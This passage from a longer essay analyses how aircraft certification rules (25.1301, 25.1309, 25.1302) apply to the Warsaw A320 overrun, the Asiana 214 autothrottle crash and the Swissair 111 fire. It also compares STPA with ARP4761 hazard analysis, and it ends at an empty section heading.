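Compressing each shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. Compressing both took 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that airspeed the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. The light load on the wheels and the flooded runway also made the tyres aquaplane, so the wheels did not spin up. The logic was partly circular, because spoilers put weight on the wheels by reducing the wings' lift, but the logic prevented them from deploying until the wheels were already loaded or turning.

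The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 m beyond its end. The commission estimated that it needed about another 310 m to stop. A rough calculation gives an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s² between full touchdown and the end of the runway. If the aircraft had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped after about 2,000 m, some 40 m before the end of the runway. The delay was clearly important, but that margin is too thin to prove that earlier braking would have prevented the accident.

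The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The crew had not reacted to the tailwind shown on their displays, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission added that design features had "limited the feasibility of applying available braking systems", and that the manual contained too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing. The crew could not override the logic for the spoilers and reversers.

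The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override and to consider allowing more reverse thrust in an emergency. It asked Lufthansa to add corrections for higher landing speeds to its manual. The two recommendations to Airbus were about what the aircraft was designed to do, and none of the three concerned a broken part.

### Which rule should have caught it?

The A320 predates the current wording of the American rules, so applying them to the Warsaw accident tests the rules rather than Airbus's compliance. Three of these rules might apply.

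**Unsuitable function (25.1301).** The logic was meant to stop the devices from deploying in flight, where a thrust reverser can be deadly. Compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels are sensible signs that an aircraft has landed, so the equipment was of an appropriate kind for that purpose. Its suitability is less clear if the stated function also includes releasing the devices promptly after touchdown. An assessor could then ask how soon a landed aircraft meets the conditions. EASA's suggested question about assumptions would help, since the logic assumed that an aircraft on the runway quickly loads both legs or spins up its wheels. But an assessor could approve this kind of logic without examining the 6,300 kg figure.

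**Failure to perform as intended (25.1309(a)(1))** seems to be the closest fit, because wet runways, crosswinds and extra speed for windshear are all foreseeable. The objection is that the tailwind was almost twice the limit, and the FAA ties the operating conditions to the envelope in the flight manual.

The Warsaw accident happened in a wind outside the permitted limits, but much of the delay in deploying the reversers could have occurred within them. A tailwind increases speed over the ground, which lengthens the stop and makes aquaplaning more likely, but the load on the landing gear legs depends mainly on airspeed. At Warsaw the left leg did not compress fully until the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. If an A320 had touched down at the same airspeed and bank angle in a permitted wind, its reversers would probably have deployed about as late. It would have had a better chance of stopping,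 because it would have been moving more slowly over the ground.

The harder problem is deciding what "intended" means. If it means what the specification says, the applicant need only show that the spoilers extend once each leg carries 6,300 kg, as they did at Warsaw. If it means helping to stop the aircraft after it lands, the applicant has to examine a range of realistic landings, including light and uneven ones.

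Under 25.1309(b), the Warsaw accident can be classed as a requirements error that led to a failure condition. Any competent functional hazard assessment would list the loss of spoilers and reversers on landing. The FAA's definition of a failure condition covers errors and takes account of external events such as runway conditions. The guidance also calls for special attention to events that could affect "more than one system performing operationally similar functions". This happened at Warsaw, where one lightly loaded landing gear leg delayed both the spoilers and the reversers, and poor contact with the runway delayed the wheel brakes too.

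The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not cover a single badly chosen threshold, even one that delays several systems at once, because a system that follows its specified threshold has not failed.

Whether the threshold was a mistake is also debatable. A lower one would have released the devices sooner after a light touchdown, but made release more likely when the aircraft was not firmly on the ground, as in a bounce. If the designers had considered a landing like this one and accepted the delay, it was a trade-off that turned out badly, not an oversight. The commission asked Airbus about an override rather than a change to the threshold, which suggests it was at least as concerned that the crew had no other way to release the devices as it was about the threshold itself.

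### A method that does not start from failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT. It treats safety as a problem of control, so an analyst can look for dangerous behaviour whether or not anything has failed. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, describe the steps:

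1. Define the accidents to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops, with pilots controlling automation and automation controlling the physical parts.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur.

At Warsaw, withholding the spoilers from an aircraft that had landed was an unsafe control action. To explain how this could happen, an analyst examines the controller's "process model", the information about the aircraft's state on which the controller acts. Accidents often happen when that information is wrong, and here it was wrong for two controllers. The spoiler logic treated the aircraft as still in the air because the sensor readings did not meet its test for being on the ground, while the pilots wrongly took the contact on the right side to mean that both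 main legs were down. An analyst could identify both scenarios without assuming a broken part, although this is much easier after the accident.

In a 2014 MIT report, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP4761 on the wheel brake example and found hazards missing from the standard's analysis. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson presented the work at a conference in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (2015).

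Abrecht and colleagues, who include Leveson, attribute the differences to how the two methods handle pilots and software. The ARP4761 analysis placed the pilots outside the system and treated them mainly as people who deal with physical failures, so it left out hazards caused by their own mistakes. The STPA analysis included the pilots in the system. It also produced requirements for what the software should do, whereas ARP4761 left software to DO-178.

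The safety requirements from ARP4761 were mostly probabilities, while STPA produced functional requirements, including some for hazards that involve no failure. A probability target for losing the spoilers would not have helped at Warsaw, but a requirement that they deploy within a set time of any touchdown would have made the designers examine the deployment logic.

### How strong is the comparison?

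In the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Matthew Squair pointed out that the MIT team had compared its method with a worked example that SAE wrote to teach the process. A real project team might have found more. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld who transcribed the Warsaw report, replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods. He agreed that the traditional techniques miss hazards, but was wary of generalising from this case.

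Ladkin also gave a reason not to treat STPA as complete. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson applied a different method to an example from Leveson's book and found problems that STPA had missed. One of Ladkin's colleagues then found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin preferred to add completeness checks to the existing methods, which engineers could do without learning a new model of accidents.

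The helicopter study by Abrecht and colleagues is somewhat better evidence, because it used a real design, the UH-60MU Black Hawk, and a traditional hazard analysis that others had done independently. Using STPA, they found the same causes as that analysis, plus others involving design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between components. But the study covered only part of the helicopter's warning system, and the people who did it had a stake in STPA.

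The FAA later sponsored a broader evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. The participants were specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and more than 80% of them had worked in certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They then compared their results with safety problems found in service, which they had not known about beforehand. They found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

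This is a reasonable test, and withholding the known problems makes it more convincing. The main reservations are that Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018) with Leveson, and that many of the findings are the participants' opinions after training in the method. The evaluation does not represent FAA policy. Still, the regulators' own specialists described losses that occur without any failure as a known gap, for which regulators had no clear, recognised solution or effective guidance.

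### The reply from ARP4761's defenders

Defenders of the existing process can argue that critics have judged ARP4761 in isolation. They have three main points:

- The definition of a failure condition includes errors, so a mistaken requirement is already within the scope of 25.1309(b).
- ARP4754 requires engineers to check the requirements themselves, so an assessment that uses only ARP4761 leaves out the step meant to catch mistakes of this kind.
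- The FAA's instruction to consider normal responses to unusual external factors covers braking logic that responds as designed to a light touchdown on a flooded runway.

This reply is right about the scope of the rules, because 25.1309 does not ignore accidents in which every part works. An applicant who knew about the Warsaw problem could not dismiss it by arguing that nothing had failed.

The reply is much less convincing on whether the process would find the problem. The instruction about normal responses comes with no procedure. The FAA describes the functional hazard assessment as dealing with operational vulnerabilities "rather than a detailed analysis of the actual implementation", and expects applicants to do it early, when the designers may not yet have chosen a threshold for the shock absorbers. Applicants should update the assessment as the design develops, but somebody still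 has to recognise that a detail of the logic has created a new way to lose the brakes.

Checking the requirements under ARP4754 is the better safeguard, but a reviewer who assumes that a landed aircraft always has weight on both legs will approve the Warsaw logic. An analyst using STPA is more likely to ask the right question, because the method directs them to examine what happens when a command is withheld, but they still have to think of a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway.

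Although a threshold has no failure rate, the existing process could also measure how often landings expose its weakness. Engineers could use flight recordings to estimate how often an aircraft takes more than a few seconds to load both legs, and how often that happens on a short or wet runway. These estimates would help designers weigh late braking against the risk of releasing the devices in the air. They would not show whether the requirement was right, and engineers could make them only after somebody had identified the condition to look for.

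The reply is weakest on the pilots. The crew errors that the FAA's guidance lists for analysis under 25.1309(b) are those reasonably expected "after the occurrence of a failure or failure condition". At Warsaw the crew's misunderstanding began at touchdown, when all the equipment was working. Whether pilots can understand what working equipment is doing, and act on it in time, falls mainly under 25.1302.

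## The 777 autothrottle and the rule on cockpit use

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries. Roger Cox, who investigated the flight's operation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that "the automation worked exactly as designed but the crew misunderstood it".

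At Warsaw the aircraft's logic stopped the pilots from using the spoilers and reversers when they wanted them. At San Francisco the pilots could have added power at any moment, but they expected the aircraft to do it. Rule 25.1302 is meant to reduce mistakes of this kind.

### The approach

An autothrottle controls engine power by moving the thrust levers. On the 777 it can hold a selected airspeed, or it can set the power for a climb or descent while the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. It also has a mode called HOLD, in which its motors disengage and the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them.

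The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the crew let the aircraft get well above the proper path.

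To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. However, the crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below it, so the autopilot began to climb and the autothrottle pushed the levers forward. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. "HOLD" appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

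The figures below come from the NTSB's account, which the aviation writer James Albright reproduces, and from Cox.

| Time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Autopilot off; levers reach idle four seconds later |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed falls through the selected approach speed |
| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
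| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | Caution chime sounds |
| 11:27:43 | 86 ft | 109 knots | Supervising captain pushes the levers forward |

By then the engines had been at idle for 70 seconds, and the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The 777 has a low-speed protection that pilots call "wake-up". If the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and adds power. On this landing the threshold was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132. The aircraft was already slower than that at 11:27:31, about 12 seconds before the captain moved the levers. But wake-up does not work in HOLD. Cox writes that it would have brought the speed back to 137 knots if it had engaged.

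The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. When the autopilot is off, turning off both flight directors, which show the pilots where to steer, returns the autothrottle to the mode that holds speed. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the investigation, shows that each flight director switch was off at some point, but the two were never off at the same time.

### Designed behaviour that few pilots understood

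Boeing designed HOLD to let the pilot take over just by moving the levers. On older models, the pilot had to disengage the autothrottle even to adjust the power briefly. John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, told the NTSB's hearing that the company tries "not to put in design elements that override the pilot". According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, he said the principles had been the same for 31 years, from the 747 to the 787.

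That explains HOLD better than it explains the missing protection. Informa Markets points out that an autothrottle the pilot has disconnected completely will engage automatically at low speed, while one still connected but in HOLD will not. A pilot who switches the system off has surely asked for more control than one who only moves the levers, yet gets more protection.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he had moved the levers himself, as Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, reports from the NTSB's interviews. The other two pilots also expected it to maintain the speed. Many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed shared the misunderstanding. Cox gives three reasons:

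- Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception.
- The slides used in training left it out.
- The simulator exercise on wake-up never showed a case in which wake-up failed to engage.

One Asiana instructor had encountered the exception several times on approaches and warned his students about it, including the pilot of flight 214. Nobody added his warning to the company's manuals or passed it to Boeing. According to FlightGlobal, an instructor had described the behaviour as an "anomaly", and NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt replied that the aircraft was designed to operate that way.

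The NTSB gave as the probable cause that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Asiana blamed the design more than the NTSB did, and asked for a spoken low-speed alert that would leave time to recover. Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues" (AIN, 2014).

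Boeing was right about the cues. The day was clear, the runway was in view, and 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the captain pushing the levers forward. But the design made the crew's mistake more dangerous, because the pilot could switch off speed control with an action that he understood as a simple reduction in power, and the protection that would have caught the error was then unavailable.

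### What regulators noticed on the 787

Boeing's 787 has a similar autothrottle, and pilots from both authorities had questioned it before the accident. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that FAA pilot Eugene Arnold was surprised in 2010 when a 787 on a test flight slowed down in the same way. Arnold told investigators he considered it "a less-than-desirable feature".

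In a 2011 report to the FAA, before the 787 was certified, EASA called the absence of autothrottle wake-up in two modes an "inconsistency" and warned that inconsistent automation had been "a strong contributor to aviation accidents". It accepted that certification did not require wake-up at all, and only suggested a change. Boeing kept the design, arguing that authorities had already certified the autothrottle and that it had caused no problems in service. The 787 manual warns pilots that in certain modes the autothrottle will not wake up "even during large deviations from target speed". The 777 manual covered the point more briefly, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

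The 777 had flown since 1995 without a fatal accident, which gave some support to Boeing's appeal to service experience. But a clean record is weak evidence that pilots understand a system. Crews may have met the exception many times and corrected the speed themselves, as the Asiana instructor did, and accident statistics would not have included those approaches. An FAA test pilot's surprise was more informative, since he was presumably more likely than an average airline pilot to know the logic.

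After the accident, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to hold a special certification design review of how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed, and to use the results to write guidance on making such systems more intuitive. It also asked for better training on the autothrottle, including a demonstration of when it gives no protection, and for design requirements for low-energy alerts that account for the phase of flight. The 777's existing alert was designed for cruise, where an aircraft has height to spare. At San Francisco it sounded too late, about four seconds before the captain pushed the levers forward.

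### What rule 25.1302 requires

Pilots had misunderstood automation in earlier accidents too. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 pushed the nose down against an autopilot that was set to climb, and 264 people died. Such accidents in the 1990s led regulators to look harder at how cockpit design contributes to pilots' mistakes. The FAA asked a working group of human factors specialists to review its rules, and in 2004 the group recommended a new one. EASA adopted it first, in 2006 according to the FAA, though EASA's own decision has a 2007 number. The FAA's version, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), took effect on 2 July 2013, four days before the Asiana accident.

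The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats while operating the aircraft, both individually and in combination with other equipment. Four paragraphs set out what trained pilots need in order to do their tasks safely with it:

- **(a) Controls and information.** The cockpit must have the controls that the tasks require, and the crew must get the information they need.
- **(b) Presentation.** Controls and information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and accessible in a way that fits how urgent, frequent and long the task is. Where safety depends on it, they must also make the crew aware of how their own actions affect the aircraft.
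- **(c) Behaviour.** Any behaviour that matters in operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task.
- **(d) Errors.** As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

Paragraphs (a) to (c) are there to prevent mistakes. Paragraph (d) exists because even a good crew using a well-designed cockpit will make some.

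The 777 is much older than the rule, which does not automatically apply to older designs, even when manufacturers modify them. According to the FAA, the newer requirements apply if a change to the flight deck is significant but not if it is minor.

### Predictable to whom?

The autothrottle did well on one part of paragraph (c). The pilots could intervene simply by pushing the levers forward, but they did not know they needed to.

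It is harder to settle whether the autothrottle's behaviour was "predictable and unambiguous". An engineer could argue that it was, because the same inputs always produce the same mode, the display shows which mode is active, and a pilot who knows the exception can predict exactly what will happen. But when Cessna complained that the rule ignored differences in pilots' backgrounds, the FAA replied that behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous to a qualified crew, so consistent logic alone is not enough. By that standard the evidence is against the autothrottle, since its behaviour surprised the Asiana crew, many other 777 pilots and an FAA test pilot.

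Boeing could answer that these pilots lacked the right training, and the FAA also says that the design need not compensate for deficiencies in training or experience. If "trained" means knowing about the exception, the autothrottle passes, but so would almost any confusing design that its manufacturer had described somewhere. EASA warns against relying on training in this way. It says that authorities in the past accepted features known to contribute to errors because training or procedures were supposed to reduce the risk, and that this was often the wrong decision. The more sensible test is whether pilots with the training airlines actually give can predict what the equipment will do.

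Manufacturers cannot easily apply that test, because they usually seek approval before anyone has settled the training programme. Cessna raised this problem too, and the FAA answered that applicants need only document novel, complex or highly integrated features, and any new assumptions that could affect training time or crew procedures.

The autothrottle looks weakest under paragraphs (b) and (d). Pulling the levers back had an effect that the pilot needed to know about, and the main sign of it was a green word on a display. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's observation that pilots often miss such mode changes, especially unexpected ones. Wake-up is the sort of feature that paragraph (d) calls for to help pilots manage errors, but it was unavailable after one of the errors that made it necessary. The phrase "to the extent practicable" gives a manufacturer some room to argue, but it would be hard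 to argue that wake-up in HOLD was impracticable when it already worked with the autothrottle disconnected.

The failure analysis under 25.1309(b) would probably not have found the problem. A functional hazard assessment should list the loss of automatic speed control, and engineers can calculate how often faults would cause it. But at San Francisco, a pilot caused the loss by moving the levers in a way the designers had provided for.

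### Testing a statement of intended function

Examining what the equipment is for should help at an earlier stage. Describing the 777's autothrottle as a system that "maintains the selected airspeed" leaves out when it stops doing so. That description sounds more precise than "enhance situation awareness", which EASA considers too vague, but it has a similar fault.

EASA gives applicants seven questions for checking whether a statement is specific enough. The answers here are for the autothrottle and are written with hindsight.

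| Question | Answer for the 777 autothrottle |
|---|---|
| Does each feature and function have a stated purpose? | HOLD gives the pilot control of power. Wake-up protects against low speed. Neither purpose explains why HOLD should disable wake-up. |
| Does the statement describe the crew's tasks? | It should tell pilots that in HOLD they have to control the speed themselves. |
| What assessments, decisions and actions should the crew base on the information? | They should read the word "HOLD" and take over the power. |
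| What other information will they combine with it? | Airspeed, lever position and the selected altitude, which caused the unwanted climb. |
| Does the system interfere with the use of other systems? | It interacts with them. The flight director switches can change the autothrottle's mode. |
| What does the statement assume about the operating environment? | That a crew in HOLD will have time to notice a falling speed, which is less likely close to the ground. |
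| What abilities does it assume beyond those the regulations require? | That pilots remember a rare exception and notice a mode change while busy with a difficult approach. |

The first and last questions are the most useful. An assessor who asked what each feature was for would have had to consider HOLD and wake-up together, and their conflict is easy to see on paper. Answering the last question turns the manufacturer's expectations of pilots into claims that somebody can check.

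EASA normally expects the level of detail found in a handbook, but that might not have been enough here, because the handbook was part of the problem. If Boeing had written its statement with only as much detail as the 777 manual, it might have mentioned the exception only briefly, or in words that an assessor could misread as easily as a pilot could. A better statement would list every mode in which the low-speed protection is unavailable, with one line per mode. That list would have shown the inconsistency that EASA later found by flying the 787.

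### Evidence and scrutiny

An applicant can support its case with a description of the design, a comparison with an approved design, analysis, simulator sessions or flight tests. For the autothrottle, analysis could have identified the modes without low-speed protection, but only trials with pilots could show whether they understood those modes. The trials would need the right scenario, because a crew told to demonstrate wake-up will watch the airspeed. A better trial would put pilots high on an approach, give them other work to do, and test whether they noticed HOLD after pulling back the levers.

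The amount of evidence depends on three features of the design. The FAA's advisory circular, published with the rule under the same title, describes them in much the same way as EASA:

- *Integration* is how far systems depend on one another in ways that affect the crew's work.
- *Complexity* is judged from the pilot's side. It includes how much information the pilot has to use, and controls with several modes.
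- *Novelty* covers new technology, new procedures, new ways of interacting with a system, and new uses of an old system that change the crew's tasks.

A novel feature gets more scrutiny if it is also complex. The applicant then lists the requirements that apply to each feature and how it will meet them.

This is a reasonable way to divide limited time, but the 787's autothrottle shows a weakness in it. The system scored high on integration and complexity because its behaviour depended on the autopilot mode, the flight directors and the levers. It scored low on novelty because Boeing had used the same principles for decades. A familiar feature usually gets a less rigorous examination, even if pilots have misunderstood it since its introduction. Scoring novelty is a good way to find where engineers lack experience, but a poor way to find pilots' undiscovered mistaken beliefs.

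Applicants also had doubts about the evidence. In comments on the FAA's proposal, Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected offices to disagree about them. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, wrote that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule. The FAA replied that disagreements came from having no criteria at all, and that methods would improve with experience. That is plausible, but it also means the rule was less tested in 2013 than its formal wording might suggest.

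### The crew that the rule assumes

Both authorities let the applicant assume that the crew is qualified, trained in the equipment and permitted to fly the aircraft. They also limit which errors the design has to deal with. EASA's paragraph (d) assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith". The FAA's version excludes errors committed with malicious intent, through recklessness that shows a substantial disregard for safety, or as a result of violence or threats. Neither version covers lapses of skill in manual flying.

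Pilots can act in good faith without following every procedure. The FAA gives the example of pilots who deliberately ignore a valid alert because they believe it is false. Their error is intentional, but they did not intend harm. They may have learned to ignore the alert because the design produces frequent false ones. The applicant has to deal with this case. Cessna objected that the rule should aim at reducing false alerts, and the FAA answered that another rule already did.

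If 25.1302 covered malice, an assessor could hardly approve a working set of controls, because a pilot needs full control of the aircraft to fly it safely, and someone who wanted to crash could do damage with almost any control. Because the rule excludes malice, a finding of compliance doesn't show how much damage a hostile user could do with the equipment. This gap matters far more for a general-purpose AI model that anyone can use.

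### Why crew error has no target probability

Because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error, the rule on cockpit use has no counterpart to the probability targets for failures. Some crew behaviour is easy to count. Lacagnina quotes a figure from the NTSB's report that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, although procedures require them to go around. This figure shows that a designer would be badly wrong to rely on crews to abandon bad approaches, but it does not measure how often a crew will misunderstand HOLD. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring on flight 214 to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, all of which vary between flights and airlines.

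Simulator trials could give rough rates for particular errors, but they could not show that an error is extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that crews make a given mistake on fewer than one approach in 1,000, an applicant would need about 3,000 independent trials without that mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for pilots, training and conditions like those in the trials. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may be more alert than a tired crew after a ten-hour flight.

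Assumptions about pilots still enter the failure analysis when an applicant relies on the crew to respond in a certain way, as Boeing did with MCAS. Industry has paid more attention to these assumptions since the 737 MAX accidents. GAMA (2023), a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's human factors group, reviews the recommendations made after the accidents. Its twelve topics include assumptions about flight crews, how quickly pilots respond, and how to choose representative pilots for evaluations. These questions are narrower and easier to answer than the question of how likely crew error is overall. For example, an applicant who assumes that pilots will notice a mode change within a few seconds can test this by timing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator.

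## Cabin entertainment: harm from equipment safety does not need

The brakes, spoilers and autothrottle in the earlier cases all help pilots fly or stop the aircraft. Airliners also carry equipment that only makes the journey more pleasant, and nobody is in danger if it stops working. Certification still has to cover this equipment because it shares power, space and wiring with systems needed for safety.

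On 2 September 1998, Swissair flight 111, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, caught fire above the ceiling near the cockpit and crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia. All 229 people on board died. The fire probably started in the wiring of the passengers' entertainment system.

### How the system won approval

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* describes the entertainment system, which let passengers use touch screens to choose films, music, games, news and gambling. Swissair ordered it in May 1996 from Interactive Flight Technologies. That company made the components but lacked the expertise to integrate them into an aircraft or certify them, so it hired Hollingsead International to design and carry out the installation. Hollingsead in turn hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify it. The FAA had authorised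 Santa Barbara to issue supplemental type certificates on its behalf, which approve changes to a certified design.

In August 1996 Santa Barbara sent the FAA a letter describing the project as a "non-essential, non-required passenger entertainment" system. Using a qualitative safety analysis under 25.1309, the company concluded that no single failure or combination of hidden failures would prevent safe flight and landing or add significantly to the crew's work. The FAA asked for two more tests, one of how the new seat trays would behave in a crash and one of the flammability of materials added to the cabin. It accepted the letter in October.

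The regulations neither use nor define the phrase "non-essential, non-required", and the FAA's guidance at the time called for a failure analysis of every system. In practice, engineers apply the phrase to equipment whose failures they assume to be minor, which lets them rely on judgement and on experience with similar systems. This shortcut is sensible for assessing loss of the function, since losing films only inconveniences passengers. But it classifies equipment by its use, and a film player's power cable can start a fire just as a flight instrument's can.

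### The switch that missed the entertainment system

The MD-11's cockpit has a CABIN BUS switch. A bus is a shared electrical supply, and this switch cuts power to all cabin services except emergency ones. Using it was the first step on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin. The switch lets pilots disconnect a smoking component in the cabin without first identifying it.

Hollingsead first planned to power the entertainment system from the cabin bus. Its engineers found that the bus could not supply all 257 seats, so they moved the system to AC Bus 2, which the switch does not control. Nobody sent the FAA a revised letter. In April 1997 Swissair decided, for economic reasons, to equip only first and business class. The aircraft that crashed received its system after that decision and had 61 equipped seats, so the original reason for avoiding the cabin bus may no longer have applied.

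Neither Hollingsead nor Santa Barbara had staff who knew the MD-11's electrical design. They assumed Swissair would supply knowledge of the aircraft, while Swissair assumed its contractors had it.

The system had no master switch of its own. Crews could shut it down by pulling a small circuit breaker, but this only stopped the output of the power supply units, and the 115-volt cables feeding those units stayed live. The board thought crews would reasonably have expected the CABIN BUS switch to disconnect the system.

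The board called this arrangement a "latent unsafe condition" and found that it did not comply with the aircraft's type certificate. No part had to fail for the condition to exist, because the designers had connected the entertainment system to power in a way that stopped a cockpit switch from doing what pilots relied on it to do.

### What the board could establish about the fire

The bypassed switch probably made no difference to flight 111. The pilots noticed an unusual smell about 53 minutes after departure and attributed it to the air conditioning. They turned off the CABIN BUS switch 13 minutes later, and the autopilot disconnected 24 seconds after that. The board believed the fire was already self-sustaining when smoke first appeared in the cockpit, so even starting the right checklist immediately would probably not have changed the fire's course. The board found no link between the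 bypassed switch and the start or spread of the fire.

The evidence that the system's wiring started the fire is stronger but still incomplete. CBS News' *No Chance In '98 Swissair Crash* reports that the board concluded the spark "most likely" started in that wiring, but could not say unequivocally what caused the fire. Aviation Week's *Swissair 111 Crash Spurs 23 Safety Recommendations From TSB* reports that investigators would not identify arcing in the wiring as the event that started the fire.

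An electrical arc can exceed 5,500 °C without drawing enough current for long enough to trip a conventional circuit breaker. Two of the system's power cables had arced without tripping their breakers. But fire can also cause arcs by destroying insulation, so investigators needed to know whether the arcs or the fire had come first. They tried to tell from the surface chemistry of the melted copper. In a blind trial, the method correctly identified only 7 of 14 samples made in clean air. Of 10 samples made in a fire, it misclassified one and gave no clear answer on the rest. The investigators did not use the method to judge the cables.

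They also could not establish how the cables ran through the aircraft. The approved drawings did not show a route for the area behind the cockpit's circuit breaker panel, and installers had routed the cables differently on different aircraft. On some of Swissair's other MD-11s, the cables pressed against the edge of an electronics box hard enough to dent their insulation.

Much of the fire's fuel came from the aircraft's own materials. According to Walker's *Report says crew were unaware of severity of fire*, investigators considered flammable materials the main contributing factor, including insulation blankets covered in metallised plastic film. The blankets had passed the required Bunsen burner test because the film shrank away from the flame, but they burned readily when testers used cotton swabs soaked in burning alcohol. In 1997, the manufacturer had recommended replacing them. The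 blankets had not failed as insulation, but they could still spread a fire.

Swissair 111 is therefore not a clear case of working equipment destroying an aircraft. If an entertainment cable did start the fire, that was a wiring fault, which falls under the failure requirements of 25.1309(b). The bypassed switch is the better example of harm without failure, although the harm was only potential. Swissair later voluntarily removed the system from its aircraft, according to *Swissair 111*, an account by the pilots' union ALPA. In a review, the FAA found shortcomings in Santa Barbara's procedures and in its own monitoring of the project.

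### Equipment that does not have to work

Before the 2024 amendments, 25.1301 required every item of installed equipment to "function properly when installed", so the films had to play properly too. In May 1996, the month Swissair ordered its system, the FAA asked its advisers to work on revising the equipment rules, partly so that entertainment devices would no longer have to meet their specifications. EASA included the resulting changes in the first edition of CS-25 in 2003, and the FAA adopted its own version in 2024.

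Under the amended rules, equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety must perform as intended (25.1309(a)(1)). All other equipment comes under 25.1309(a)(2), which requires that it, "functioning normally or abnormally", does not adversely affect the safety of the airplane or its occupants. The FAA can approve such equipment even if it does not perform as intended. For example, a seat screen can pass without ever playing a film, but it fails if it endangers the aircraft, even when it plays films as intended.

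The word "normally" distinguishes this paragraph from the failure requirements. An applicant has to consider how the equipment affects the aircraft and its occupants when nothing has gone wrong, but does not have to show that the equipment performs its function well.

EASA's version requires such equipment to be "not a source of danger" in itself. The manufacturer Bombardier asked the FAA to use that wording. The FAA declined but said the two phrases have "generally the same meaning", because something that is not a source of danger is, broadly, safe. That seems right, although the American text helps an assessor more because it explicitly mentions normal operation.

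The FAA's explanation is stricter than either phrase suggests. The applicant must verify that the equipment has *no* safety effect, either in normal operation or when it fails. The equipment must not reduce what the airplane can do, add to the flight crew's work, or affect the safety of passengers or cabin crew.

Swissair's first two installations, with all 257 seats equipped, would have had trouble meeting that standard. In warm weather, the system gave off so much heat that the cabin became difficult to cool. Crews were supposed to change a ventilation setting and, if the cabin was still too warm after four hours, shut the system down. Under a strict reading of the FAA's explanation, that extra work would count against approval even if every component worked.

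Applicants need much less evidence than the standard might suggest. They can use normal installation practices to isolate the equipment, then rely on a qualitative evaluation based on engineering judgement. They need not do all the electromagnetic interference testing required for equipment under 25.1309(a)(1), but they may need formal tests or analysis if a fault might produce emissions that disturb that equipment.

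This is uncomfortably close to what Santa Barbara did in 1996. The main improvement is that it explicitly mentions normal operation. An engineer who considered how the working system affected the rest of the aircraft would have had reason to check where the system got its power, and might then have noticed the problem with the switch. But that engineer would have needed to know the MD-11, and neither of the two companies responsible for the design and its approval had anyone with that knowledge.

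Deciding which paragraph applies also takes judgement. Boeing and two trade associations wanted 25.1309(a)(1) to cover only equipment "whose function is necessary for safe operation", because they feared it would otherwise cover convenience items. The FAA refused because that wording would have excluded systems whose failure could affect safety. Its choice is sensible, but it means an applicant must judge whether a malfunction could be dangerous before knowing how closely to examine the equipment. An applicant who wrongly decides it could not will examine the equipment less closely, and so is less likely to discover the mistake. Section 25.1309(b) still provides some protection, because it applies to all installed equipment.

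### Innocuity in NASA's Overarching Properties

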